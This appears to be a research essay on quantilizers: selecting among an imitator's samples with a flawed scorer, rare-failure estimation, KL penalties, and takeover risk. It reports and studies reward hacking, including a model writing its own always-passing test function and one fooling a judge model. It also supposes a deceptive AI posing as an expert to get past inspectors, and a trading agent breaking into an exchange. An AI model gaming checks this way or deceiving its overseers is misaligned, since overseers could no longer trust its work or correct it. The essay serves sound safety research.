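A designer who has to select step by step could instead spread a fixed allowance over the steps. To keep the total factor at 100 over 20 steps, the system can keep the top 79% of actions at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it can discard only the worst 0.46% at each step, which would remove the most obviously bad actions but would not make the system much more capable than the imitator.

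### Best-of-n with flawed scorers

Best-of-n experiments give some idea of how much selection real systems tolerate, since n samples correspond roughly to q = 1/n. An error is exploitable only if the generator proposes something a trusted human would not do and the scorer overrates it. Most of these experiments measure only the scorer's errors.

The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and used these as proxies to select among a language model's answers. As selection grew stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. The gain from best-of-n closely followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL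 divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. They settled on this formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because that divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, n, the second point takes far more samples to reach than the first. If the score peaked at 20 samples, for example, it would not fall back to its starting level until about 10,000. This supports the case for mild selection, since a designer who uses two or three times as many samples as the peak requires loses little.

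Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. In their setting, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the original model, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model defined what counted as good, so the errors in this experiment came from the scorer. Gao and colleagues also briefly varied the generator. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a better generator would not have reduced the exploitation much. However, both models had learned from the same human demonstrations, and the experiment could not detect bad outputs that the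 gold model scored highly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this study as its closest predecessor and notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the scorer. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew subsets of 8,192. The table lists the scorers from smallest to largest and shows how the accuracy of one generator, Mistral-7B, changed on the GSM8K school math problems, relative to its accuracy without selection.

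| Scorer | Best-of-8,192 | Capped selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +25% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% |

The generator and its errors were the same in every row, so the difference between −12% and +64% comes from the scorer. With a good scorer, picking the best of 8,192 answers was far better than not selecting, so strong selection does not always make results worse.

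The last column shows a method that Huang and colleagues designed to avoid the decline. It rejects answers that score below a cutoff and accepts the others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much more likely any answer can become, and drawing more samples does not raise that limit. Accuracy therefore stays roughly level as the number of samples grows. The limit turned a loss into a small gain with the worst scorer but reduced the gain with the best one. These figures use the best limit for each case, which a designer could find only by checking whether some answers were correct.

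*From Curiosity to Caution* reports a similar remedy on the same problems. Adjusting the scores pessimistically kept accuracy rising as the number of samples grew.

Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built errors into a scorer. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made each response's score equal to its true reward, except among the top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. From about 50 samples onwards, best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softer rule that picks at random among the n samples but favours those with high scores. When tuned, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward.

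They also state a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This would make tuning easy, because a designer could measure the true reward on a sample of outputs and raise n until the reward stopped improving.

But the theorem needs a further condition. For best-of-n, it is enough that the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose instead that an output is good if its proxy score ranks in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good output is then 51% with one sample, 10% with 10, 90% with 1,000 and almost zero with 100,000, so it changes direction twice.

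Rare imitator errors could easily break that condition. An error with a probability of one in a million will appear in fewer than 1% of batches of 8,192 samples, so a curve that is still rising at that point provides almost no evidence about such errors. A designer who stops at a few dozen samples will seldom encounter one, but the experiments cannot show that drawing more samples is safe.

### When the generator's errors matter

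The clearest evidence about generators comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write solutions to short coding problems until one passed a set of unit tests, which check a program's output on a few inputs. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find wrong solutions that had passed the unit tests.

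This procedure is effectively a quantilizer. Because the score is pass-or-fail, resampling until a solution passes is the same as drawing at random from the model's passing solutions, with q equal to its pass rate. Selection is stronger on harder problems, where the pass rate is lower. For example, q is 0.31 when the model passes the tests 31% of the time and 0.011 when it passes 1.1% of the time.

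Suppose that on both problems the model writes a wrong solution that passes the tests 1% of the time. On the easy problem it writes a correct solution 30% of the time, so about 3% of the passing solutions are wrong. On the hard problem it writes a correct solution 0.1% of the time, so about 91% of the passing solutions are wrong. These shares again depend on the ratio of g to ε, and drawing more samples cannot improve them.

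Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern across models. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so the scorer and the generator both contributed. But the tests were the same for every model, so the differences between models came from the generators.

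They also calculated how many attempts to allow when a wrong solution does harm. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding nothing that passed earned 0. For each model they tried limits of up to 200 attempts, ignoring computing costs. When the penalty for wrong solutions was realistic, the best limit was often below 10. For some weak models, it was zero. Easy problems produce a passing solution within the first few attempts, so extra attempts mostly help on hard problems, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong.

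Those results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the generator hardly mattered, but the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured the average quality of answers to broad requests, where a slightly worse answer scores only slightly lower. The other study looked at programs, which are either right or wrong, and a weak model may almost never get a hard one right. Taking a rare harmful action is more like getting a hard program right.

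When the score is pass or fail, Bayes' rule separates the generator's contribution from the scorer's. The odds that a selected output is correct are the generator's odds of being correct, multiplied by the scorer's pass rate for correct outputs and divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. Suppose a scorer passes 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Half of the selected outputs are correct if the generator is right 10% of the time, but only about 8% of them are correct if it is right 1% of the time.

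The ROC curve shows how those two pass rates change as the pass mark moves. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the curve's shape determines the accuracy, on each question, of both best-of-n and resampling until an answer passes, and confirms this on math problems with two families of language models. Resampling did better than best-of-n for the same amount of computing.

Selecting repeatedly during a solution seems riskier than selecting once at the end. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* studies systems that use a scorer to choose which partial solutions to continue. With few samples, this beat sampling complete solutions independently. As the number of samples grew, the advantage shrank and eventually reversed, for both 7-billion-parameter models and both sets of problems tested. The researchers attribute the reversal to errors in how the scorer ranked candidates.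 This fits the concern about compounding, since a scorer used at every step has more opportunities to favour a mistake.

Other work found no such limit. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a language model generate many random answers and check them itself. Performance kept improving as they scaled this up, enough to lift Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's reasoning model o1-Preview. A model can check answers to reasoning problems, so the proxy stays close to the truth even under strong selection, but quantilization is meant for tasks where the proxy does not stay close.

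### Robots that choose among an imitator's proposals

Robotics has the closest thing to a quantilizer built on a learned imitator. A model trained on recorded behaviour proposes several actions, a second model called a critic estimates how well each will turn out, and the robot takes the one with the highest estimate. BCQ, a 2019 method, works this way. In EMaQ, from 2021, the number of proposals N sets how far the robot moves from copying the recorded behaviour (N = 1) towards maximizing over everything the imitator might propose (N very large).

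*VGAS* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a proof from EMaQ to robots that choose a short sequence of movements at a time. The proof shows that increasing N never makes the robot perform worse if the critic's estimates are exactly right. Any decline must therefore come from the critic's mistakes, though the imitator determines which of those mistakes can be exploited.

They tested this on 40 simulated tasks, such as picking up a particular object. They gave the imitator only five human demonstrations of each task, so it usually reached for the right object but often missed slightly. Plain imitation succeeded 39.8% of the time. Using an ordinary critic to choose among the imitator's proposals lowered this to 37.9%.

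The researchers explain that the critic overrated some of the near-misses, so the robot preferred them, and each one carried it further into positions that the demonstrations did not cover. These near-misses were exploitable errors because the demonstrators would rarely have made them, they caused failures, and the critic scored them highly. The standard number of proposals was only eight, so even mild selection can make an imitator worse. Here it did only slight harm, as a defender of mild selection would expect.

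Training the critic to give lower estimates to all unfamiliar actions raised the success rate to 42.2%. Xu and colleagues raised it further, to 49.0%, with a critic that lowers a proposal's score in proportion to its distance from what the human demonstrator did. The same system without that penalty succeeded 36.4% of the time. The imitator was the same throughout, so its errors did little damage once the score also reflected the human demonstrations.

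On one group of ten tasks, they also varied the number of proposals:

| Proposals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 52.0% |
| 4 | 60.2% |
| 8 | 60.6% |
| 16 | 61.2% |

Choosing among four proposals produced almost all of the improvement, and the improvement had not reversed with 16. With up to 30 demonstrations per task, choosing among proposals still beat plain imitation, but generally by less, because the imitator had become more accurate even without selection.

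## Whether the imitator itself can serve as the trusted distribution

In the objections so far, any difference between the imitator and the trusted humans counts as an error. But Taylor's cost bound holds for any base distribution, so a designer could drop the comparison with humans and trust the imitator directly. The quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the imitator's unselected samples. If those samples are rarely harmful, it doesn't matter whether a human would have produced them.

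A developer can draw as many samples from γ̂ as the computing budget allows and have people inspect them, whereas nobody can draw fresh samples from γ at will. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly describes a trusted base as one that a designer could sample many times without getting a bad output.

Inspection can also reveal errors that are hard to detect during training. In the earlier example, the imitator gave a harmful action x a probability of 1%, and a million human records gave almost no sign of this error, but 300 samples from the imitator would have a 95% chance of including x. Inspectors would also notice harmful behaviour that the imitator had learned accurately from untrustworthy people.

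### How many samples to inspect

Suppose inspectors examine N independent samples from the imitator and find no harm. If the imitator's true rate of harm is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. The inspectors can be 95% confident that the imitator's rate is below about 3/N. Selection multiplies that rate by at most 1/q, so they can be equally confident that the quantilizer's rate of harm is below about 3/(Nq).

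The table shows how many clean samples various limits require. The last column is for inspecting the quantilizer's own outputs instead of the imitator's.

| Limit on harm after selection | Imitator, q = 0.1 | Imitator, q = 0.01 | Imitator, q = 0.001 | Quantilizer's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion | 3 million |

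At one minute per sample, 30,000 inspections would take one person about three months of full-time work. The 300 million needed for a one-in-a-million limit at q = 0.01 would take 2,500 years.

Checking the quantilizer's own outputs takes 300 inspections instead of 30,000, although producing those outputs with best-of-100 still takes 30,000 samples. The resulting limit holds only for the utility function and the q that produced them. The 30,000 clean samples from the imitator support a 1% limit at q = 0.01 for every utility function, including those not yet written. A designer who expects to revise the utility function more than 100 times would therefore need fewer inspections by checking the imitator.

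If the designers retrain the imitator after each failed test and stop at the first clean batch, the 95% confidence level no longer applies, because an imitator with a harm rate of 3/N passes about one test in twenty by luck.

The limit is on how often harm occurs, whereas Taylor's bound concerns average cost. If the worst action does a million units of harm, an imitator could produce 30,000 clean samples and still have an average hidden cost of 100 units, which selection at q = 0.01 could raise to 10,000. If operators cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, inspectors would need three million clean samples to show that the imitator causes catastrophes no more often.

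### What inspectors can miss

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every harmful sample. If they recognize only half, they need twice as many samples for the same limit. If they never recognize a certain kind of harm, no number of samples is enough.

People who forgot a harm when writing the proxy may also overlook it when inspecting, but inspection is probably easier. Someone reading a plan to cure cancer may notice that it would spread another fatal illness, even if they would never have thought to forbid that in advance. Inspectors can also spend days on one sample, which would be impractical for every output of a system in use.

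A human track record has an advantage over inspection because people carried out the recorded actions and saw at least some of the consequences, whereas inspectors usually have to predict what a plan would do. Inspectors can test a piece of code by running it in isolation, but they have no such test for an economic policy.

The samples also have to come from situations like those the system will work in. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most pre-release tests cover too few situations, are unrepresentative and are recognizable as tests. They instead take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted error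 trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%, which no one would have learned from inspecting answers to the original question.

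Even a large sample of real conversations cannot include events that have never happened, after which an imitator may behave differently.

Some harms appear only when many outputs combine. In the earlier example of an AI whose trades spell out a dangerous program, each trade would pass inspection. Inspectors could examine whole sequences instead, but twenty selections at q = 0.5 can make a sequence about a million times as likely as it is under the imitator. Limiting the quantilizer's chance of a harmful sequence to 1% would therefore require about 300 million sequences from the imitator, all harmless. Inspecting 300 of the quantilizer's own sequences and finding no harm would give the same limit, but only for the proxy used to select them.

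### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Estimating a rare failure rate by plain sampling is slow because almost every sample is harmless. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that precise estimates of failure rates around one in 100,000 take a prohibitive number of samples. Searching for inputs that cause failures is not a substitute because, as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues, there are too many possible inputs for a search to rule out catastrophic behavior.

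Angell and colleagues used a faster method, importance sampling. They sampled from an altered model that fails more often, then weighted each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model fails 10% of the time and each of those failures is 10,000 times as likely as under the original, the original model's failure rate is about one in 100,000.

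Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small version of the problem by estimating how often a random input would make a given token the top choice of language models with one, two and four layers. They used 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When each estimate was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, importance sampling over inputs was the most accurate method. A second method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and used it to calculate how often the token would be the top choice. It was less accurate but still beat plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that produces the token.

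Wu and Hilton hope such methods could detect a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Researchers would define a range of inputs so broad that every situation the model might face has some probability, then estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic. That probability could be extremely small.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to small models of this kind in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that importance sampling often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Their method breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but Wu and Hilton's second approach could do better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tended to overestimate. A designer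 choosing q should probably prefer to overestimate the error mass ε, since underestimating it would make a dangerously small q look safe.

Methods for longer outputs have advanced quickly in 2026. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling using a copy of the original model with adjusted weights. The researchers tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, and the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could check independently.

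*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model still makes a mistake that developers have trained it to avoid. In the main example, the model should compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, which shows only that the rate is below 0.15%.

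ALE reverses the effect of the training and keeps going in that reverse direction until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast it is changing, then extrapolates back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled samples and some unlabelled ones, it estimated probabilities down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

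*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* uses a similar method, which mixes a model's predictions with those of a less safe model. A commenter described how this could go wrong. Suppose a model sometimes calls people a "numbskull" or a "buffoon", and mixing in the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common. The extrapolation would then estimate the rate of "numbskull" in the original model as one in a million and miss "buffoon", even if the original model was more likely to say "buffoon".

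This weakness matters for quantilizers because the failure missed by the estimate might score highly on the proxy. These methods also need someone to specify the failure in advance, while people reading random samples may notice harms nobody had thought of. They therefore seem better suited to measuring known dangers than to replacing inspection.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied variation among prompts. They calculated each prompt's probability of drawing a harmful answer, fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and extended it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to draw a harmful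 answer.

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they tested their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that these forecasts are typically too high, but can be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate. An imitator may well fail in this way in an unfamiliar situation.

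Most of these methods require access to a model's internal workings or its output probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only the model's answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that draw the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. Together, the fractions kept at each stage give the overall probability. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. The estimates apply only to the artificial prompts used, and the method works only for behaviour that varies by degree, such as answer length.

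### Whether an unselected imitator is safe

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to trust an imitator that doesn't depend on testing. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction because it should imitate people well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human".

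Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments against this view. One is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. They answer that no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world to ensure success, so the data would be strong evidence against the simpler idea. A model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few special ones could still fit the data, but they consider it needlessly complicated.

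The twins in Cohen and colleagues' theorem are models of this complicated kind. The two papers are compatible, because an ideal imitator that only samples would almost never follow a twin. Real networks may differ from this ideal. In an online discussion, a defender of the argument suggested that a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, which would make it dangerous for part of its training.

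Another of the six arguments is that training might produce a network containing a goal-directed part that imitates humans during training and pursues its own aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to model a world beyond the computation it belongs to. They also argue that further training should gradually remove it, because its only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation, and a constant "yes" could do that just as well. They admit that this second reply depends on the network's design.

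Cohen and Hutter's main premise is less reassuring when a system selects among the imitator's samples. A takeover would be easy to distinguish from human behaviour, but an imitator that attempted one once in a million samples would be very hard to distinguish from an imitator that never did. Ten thousand samples would have only a 1% chance of including an attempt, and the attempts could add as little as about a millionth of a nat to the divergence that training minimizes. Cohen and Hutter do not discuss such selection. They also consider only extinction, so an imitator could be safe in their sense and still commit fraud or leak private data.

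*Quantilizers and Generative Models* is similarly optimistic about single samples. If a developer prompts a model to write as a good person, one sample should be about as safe as that person, and no more capable. Rarer samples are more worrying. Some might be the work of a biologist more capable than any now alive, or of an extremely capable living biologist having their best insight. Such people would still be recognizably human, but their greater power would make their mistakes more dangerous. Other samples might come from the deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

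In another reply, Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence. They point out that a human author could not write a plan that would actually take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author couldn't either. This limits how dangerous a fictional AI could be, but it doesn't rule out the deceptive AI, because deceiving one overseer is far easier than writing a working takeover plan, and human authors can write convincing lies. Text on the web also now includes the output of real AI systems, so a model trained on it learns to imitate those systems as well as human authors.

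Inspection would be a weak defence against such samples. If the deceptive AI appeared once in a million samples, there would be a 97% chance of inspecting 30,000 samples without finding it. Inspectors who found it might still approve its plan, since it would be trying to pass for a well-meaning expert. If its plans scored highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would return such a plan about once in 10,000 decisions, and a quantilizer with q of one in a million would return one every time.

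## Whether a flawed anchor is better than none

Taylor proposed quantilizers as a replacement for maximizers, not as a way to make imitators safer. So a quantilizer built on a flawed imitator might be worth having if it does less harm than a maximizer, even if it does more harm than the imitator alone.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concluded that quantilizing adds as much danger as power to a generative model. In reply, a commenter agreed that quantilizers don't make generative models safer, but said that their purpose is to be safer than systems that are not generative models. The commenter's two conditions were that the training distribution is safe and that the task doesn't need much filtering.

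The commenter compares the quantilizer with a maximizer, while the essay compares it with the plain imitator or a larger imitator trained for longer. The essay adds that selection is an inefficient way to gain ability, because a quantilizer needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of optimization. A thousand samples give only about ten bits. The commenter thought that developers might avoid repeating this sampling for every decision by training a second model on the selected outputs, if they had solved the safety problem first. Neither discusses the alternative of not building the system at all.

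Selection increases both power and danger, as the essay says, but not necessarily at the same rate. In the earlier example of an imitator that sometimes makes a harmful error, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 made the error ten times as common but still raised the true value from 1.05 to 1.51.

### An act that only a maximizer would take

The imitator in that example gives ordinary acts a probability of 0.899, good acts 0.1 and the harmful error 0.001. Their proxy scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the error does 50 units of hidden harm. Suppose there is also an act that no trusted human would take, such as a share-trading agent breaking into the exchange's records and crediting itself with a fortune. This act has a proxy score of 10 and does 10,000 units of hidden harm.

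A maximizer that searches every possible action always breaks in, which gives a true value of −9,990. If the imitator never proposes the break-in, a quantilizer can't choose it at any q. Even at q = 0.001, where the quantilizer always makes the harmful error, its true value is −47.

Real imitators rarely give an action zero probability. The table shows how the plain imitator and a 0.1-quantilizer perform as the imitator gives more probability to the break-in and less to ordinary acts. The maximizer's true value is −9,990 in every row.

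| Imitator's probability of the break-in | How often the quantilizer breaks in | True value, plain imitator | True value, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Never | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | −8.48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | −8.94 | −98.4 |
| 1 in 10 | Always | −998 | −9,990 |

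The quantilizer beats the maximizer in every row except the last, where the imitator gives the break-in a probability of q, and the commenter's reply is correct in those rows. But the quantilizer does worse than the plain imitator once the break-in's probability passes about five in a million, and worse than doing nothing once it passes about fifteen in a million. It is the best available choice only in the first two rows.

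An imitator also tends to avoid harms that are missing from the proxy, but this protection can fail. *Safety Considerations for Online Generative Modeling*, an online post, describes a generative model trained on operators who never knock over vases. The model is unlikely to knock one over unless it accidentally moves too close to a vase, where it has no operator behavior to imitate.

A maximizer can go wrong even if its values have passed a strict test. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is trained until its values disagree with human values on at most a fraction β of the possible states of the world, and then left to optimize. They call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected value to humans always falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit. They prove that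 in a finite world where humans consider no state perfect, an agent can pass this test and still have catastrophic values whenever β permits even one disagreement.

Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9 and diverting only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train. Diverting both makes them crash, which people value at 0. The agent's values match on the first three outcomes but assign the crash a 1, so an agent that maximizes those values causes the crash. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so to rule out an error on just one setting, the researchers would have to guarantee a disagreement rate below about 0.1%.

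The proof shows that catastrophic values can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues treat it as a reason to build systems that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, instead of relying solely on training before deployment. Suppose human signallers at the junction divert both trains once in a million decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer with the agent's bad values and a perfect model of the signallers would cause a crash at most once in 100,000 decisions. With an imitator that diverted both trains in a tenth of decisions, the quantilizer would cause a crash in every decision.

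### When each option has the best guarantee

A maximizer is not always the most dangerous choice. Carey used a framework called the robust reward problem to study what a designer can guarantee under different assumptions. An action's performance is its explicit reward, written by the designer, plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the demonstrated actions, and wants the strategy with the best worst case.

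Suppose the imitator in the running example supplies the demonstrations and never proposes the break-in. Its average hidden harm is 0.05, so k is 0.05. The table shows the true value each strategy can guarantee if the designer knows nothing about the hidden reward beyond what is in the first column.

| Assumption about hidden reward | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Plain imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
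| Never positive, but losses may be unlimited | None | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Losses of at most 5, benefits unlimited | 5 | −2.99 | 1.05 |
| Losses of at most 50, benefits unlimited | −40 | −47.99 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited losses and benefits | None | None | 1.05 |

The first row is Taylor's original case. The quantilizer does best here, and the maximizer has no guarantee because the action it selects never appears in the demonstrations.

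Carey proves that when losses are limited but benefits aren't, either maximizing or plain imitation has the best guarantee. The average hidden reward of −0.05 might combine large losses among the top-scoring tenth of actions with large benefits among the rest. A quantilizer that sampled only from that tenth could lose as much as the maximizer in the worst case, while earning a lower proxy score.

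A program that searches for mathematical proofs and submits them to an automatic checker is close to this case. If a bad attempt only wastes computing time, the designer has little reason to keep the program's proofs close to human ones.

With no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. An AI system that acts on its own in the wider world may well be in this position, because ordinary actions can have very large unforeseen consequences, both good and bad. Even without a guarantee, a quantilizer may still do much better than a maximizer in practice, as the break-in example shows.

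The safety guarantee requires a limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Another commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* said that it requires a limit on each action's hidden cost, and the essay's author replied that there are probably no useful limits of this kind. The comment still points to a practical difficulty, since a designer can't easily estimate the average if one rare action might have a hidden cost of a billion units.

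### Three games with bad proxies

Carey's 2019 experiments with recorded human play used proxies that were bad enough to mislead a maximizer in all three games:

- *Mountain Car.* The aim was to get out of the valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish line.
- *Hopper.* A simulated robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
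- *Video Pinball.* The proxy was the ordinary game score, while the true reward subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball there, where it could bounce indefinitely.

Over five training runs of each system, the quantilizers beat the maximizer in every game, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

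Quantilization did best in Hopper, although Carey expected it to do best in Video Pinball. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the theory gives a quantilizer a guarantee, because the hidden reward there can never be positive. The Hopper recordings that scored highest on the proxy also scored higher on the true reward, so imitating them helped. In Video Pinball, lowering q produced no clear trend even in the proxy score, perhaps because the networks had too few good recordings to learn from.

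These results support the claim that an imperfect anchor is better than none, at least when the proxy is this bad. But because Carey filtered the recordings before training the networks, the experiments provide little evidence about whether a quantilizer that selects from a learned imitator would keep its advantage over a maximizer. They also used small games in which human players had performed reasonably well.

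### Anchors in the training of language models

Few developers build quantilizers, but many face a similar choice when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. They must decide whether to use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting version, which is also a learned anchor with errors.

Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as a common addition when an automatic checker supplies the reward. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) includes it in the standard training objective but sets its weight to zero, following other recent work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, among others, have therefore dropped it for tasks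 with rule-based rewards. The paper warns that dropping it is riskier when a learned reward model or another language model supplies the reward.

One exception is *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports using the penalty on tasks with checkable answers and omitting it from the main experiments on tasks without them. Companies that don't publish their training methods may also do something different.

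If a flawed anchor is better than none, the penalty should reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers want. The evidence for this is also mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B with scores from a judge that did not reason before scoring, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When a stronger judge evaluated the results, reward hacking was similar at every weight. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not improve the true score.

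The form of the penalty may explain why. The ideal policy under a penalty with weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a dishonest answer earns one point more than an honest one and the penalty applies to the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the odds of the dishonest answer over the honest one rise by a factor of about 22,000. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³. An anchor this loose hardly restrains the model, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make the dishonest answer at most ten times as likely as it was originally.

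A stronger penalty can prevent reward hacking, but it can also prevent useful learning. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learning to write code could cheat by defining its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under one of the prompts. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also prevented most of the useful learning, so accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt. The researchers' own penalty, PPR, suppressed the cheating and kept the improvement in accuracy.

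The KL penalty result is what *Quantilizers and Generative Models* would predict, since the model became safer only by staying about as capable as the one it started from. The PPR result suggests that this trade-off can be avoided. A restraint that targets a particular kind of failure can do better than one that discourages every change, provided the designers know which failure to target.

Ackermann and colleagues train without the anchor and instead penalize the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks of the proxy. For instance, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting, but give a slightly different version a low score. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate.

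In one experiment, a small model learned to solve school math problems using scores from a larger model that could see the correct answers. Without the new penalty, the small model learned to fool the larger one, and its true reward collapsed as the gradient grew. With the penalty, the true reward stayed higher. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method also beat a KL penalty across a range of tasks. So optimization can sometimes be restrained without an anchor. But their method doesn't limit how much more likely a harmful answer can become, and they don't show that it keeps a model away from flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

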